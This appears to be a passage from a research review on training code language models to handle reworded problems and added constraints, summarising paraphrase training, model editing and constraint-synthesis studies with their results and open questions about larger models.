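To train a model to handle reworded problems, a developer can write several descriptions of each problem and reward any program that passes the original tests. But if a description leaves out a requirement, the model would be rewarded for guessing it. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the paraphrasing model to preserve all constraints and leave variable names and examples unchanged.

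Such training also needs a control, because ordinary tuning may improve a model on both the original and the reworded problems. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) includes one by tuning each of six code models on the unchanged training data and, separately, on 13 altered versions of it. If rewording hurts a model's performance less after tuning on altered data than after tuning on unchanged data, the alterations probably helped.

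*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that training on difficult paraphrases made Qwen3-8B fail less often when the same question was asked in different ways. The improvement carried over to a second set of questions and to paraphrases written by other models. The questions were factual, and the answer to such questions is usually a name or a short phrase. A program has to meet many requirements at once, so the result may not hold for code.

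A more targeted approach changes only a few of the model's parameters. *CREME* (2025) takes an original prompt and a slightly altered one, and edits the model to treat the second like the first. Each edit is meant to help with other prompts altered in the same way. Anyone using this method should also test the model on prompts whose requirements have changed, because a model that ignores small differences in wording could also miss a changed requirement.

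Other training makes models pay closer attention to requirements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, started with 1,565 problems from MBPP, LeetCode and ClassEval and added constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of loops:

1. A search procedure proposes constraints that the model being trained is likely to find hard.
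2. A second model adds one to the problem and adapts the existing solution to satisfy it.
3. The new problem survives only if the adapted solution passes the original tests and the checks for every constraint so far.
4. If the model being trained can solve the new problem, the process adds another constraint. If it can't, the problem goes into the training set.

After three rounds of synthesis and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B satisfied all the constraints on 61.4% of problems in a separate test, up from 28.0%. But the share of programs that both satisfied all the constraints and worked rose only from 15.2% to 25.7%. For Seed-Coder-8B, that share rose from 29.0% to 31.4%. Following instructions about a program's form is evidently easier to teach than writing a correct program under those instructions.

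Huang, Chen and colleagues also found that models fail more often on problems with more constraints. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B met all the constraints on 14.2% of problems with four to six of them, and on 2.4% of those with seven or more. In the first group it met about 66% of the individual constraints. At that rate, it would meet all of five independent constraints about 12% of the time, so the 14.2% score doesn't show that the constraints interfered with one another. These constraints also change which programs are acceptable, so the training provides little evidence of how a model would handle a faithful rewording.

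### The limits of current training and the gap at frontier scale

These results suggest that developers should not rely only on training models in single skills, especially for long tasks or tasks with branches. Training on combined skills helps, but it hasn't produced a general ability to combine skills.

The models in these training experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion. Larger models may benefit more from single-skill training because they can already combine steps in more ways. Their developers also train them on long agent tasks, which combine many skills. Outsiders don't know what a model like GPT-5.6-Sol was trained on, so they can't tell whether more training on combined problems would reduce its failures on CodeWalk.

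It is also unclear how far practice with one kind of combination carries over to another. CodeWalk's repair training and testing both used bugs in shared files. A stronger test would be to train a large open model on such bugs, then evaluate it on chained functions, problems like those in HumanEval Pro, and successive changes to one code base. A second copy of the model would get the same amount of training on single problems of equal difficulty. If the first copy also did better on the new kinds of combination, that would be good evidence that it had learned something general about combining solutions.
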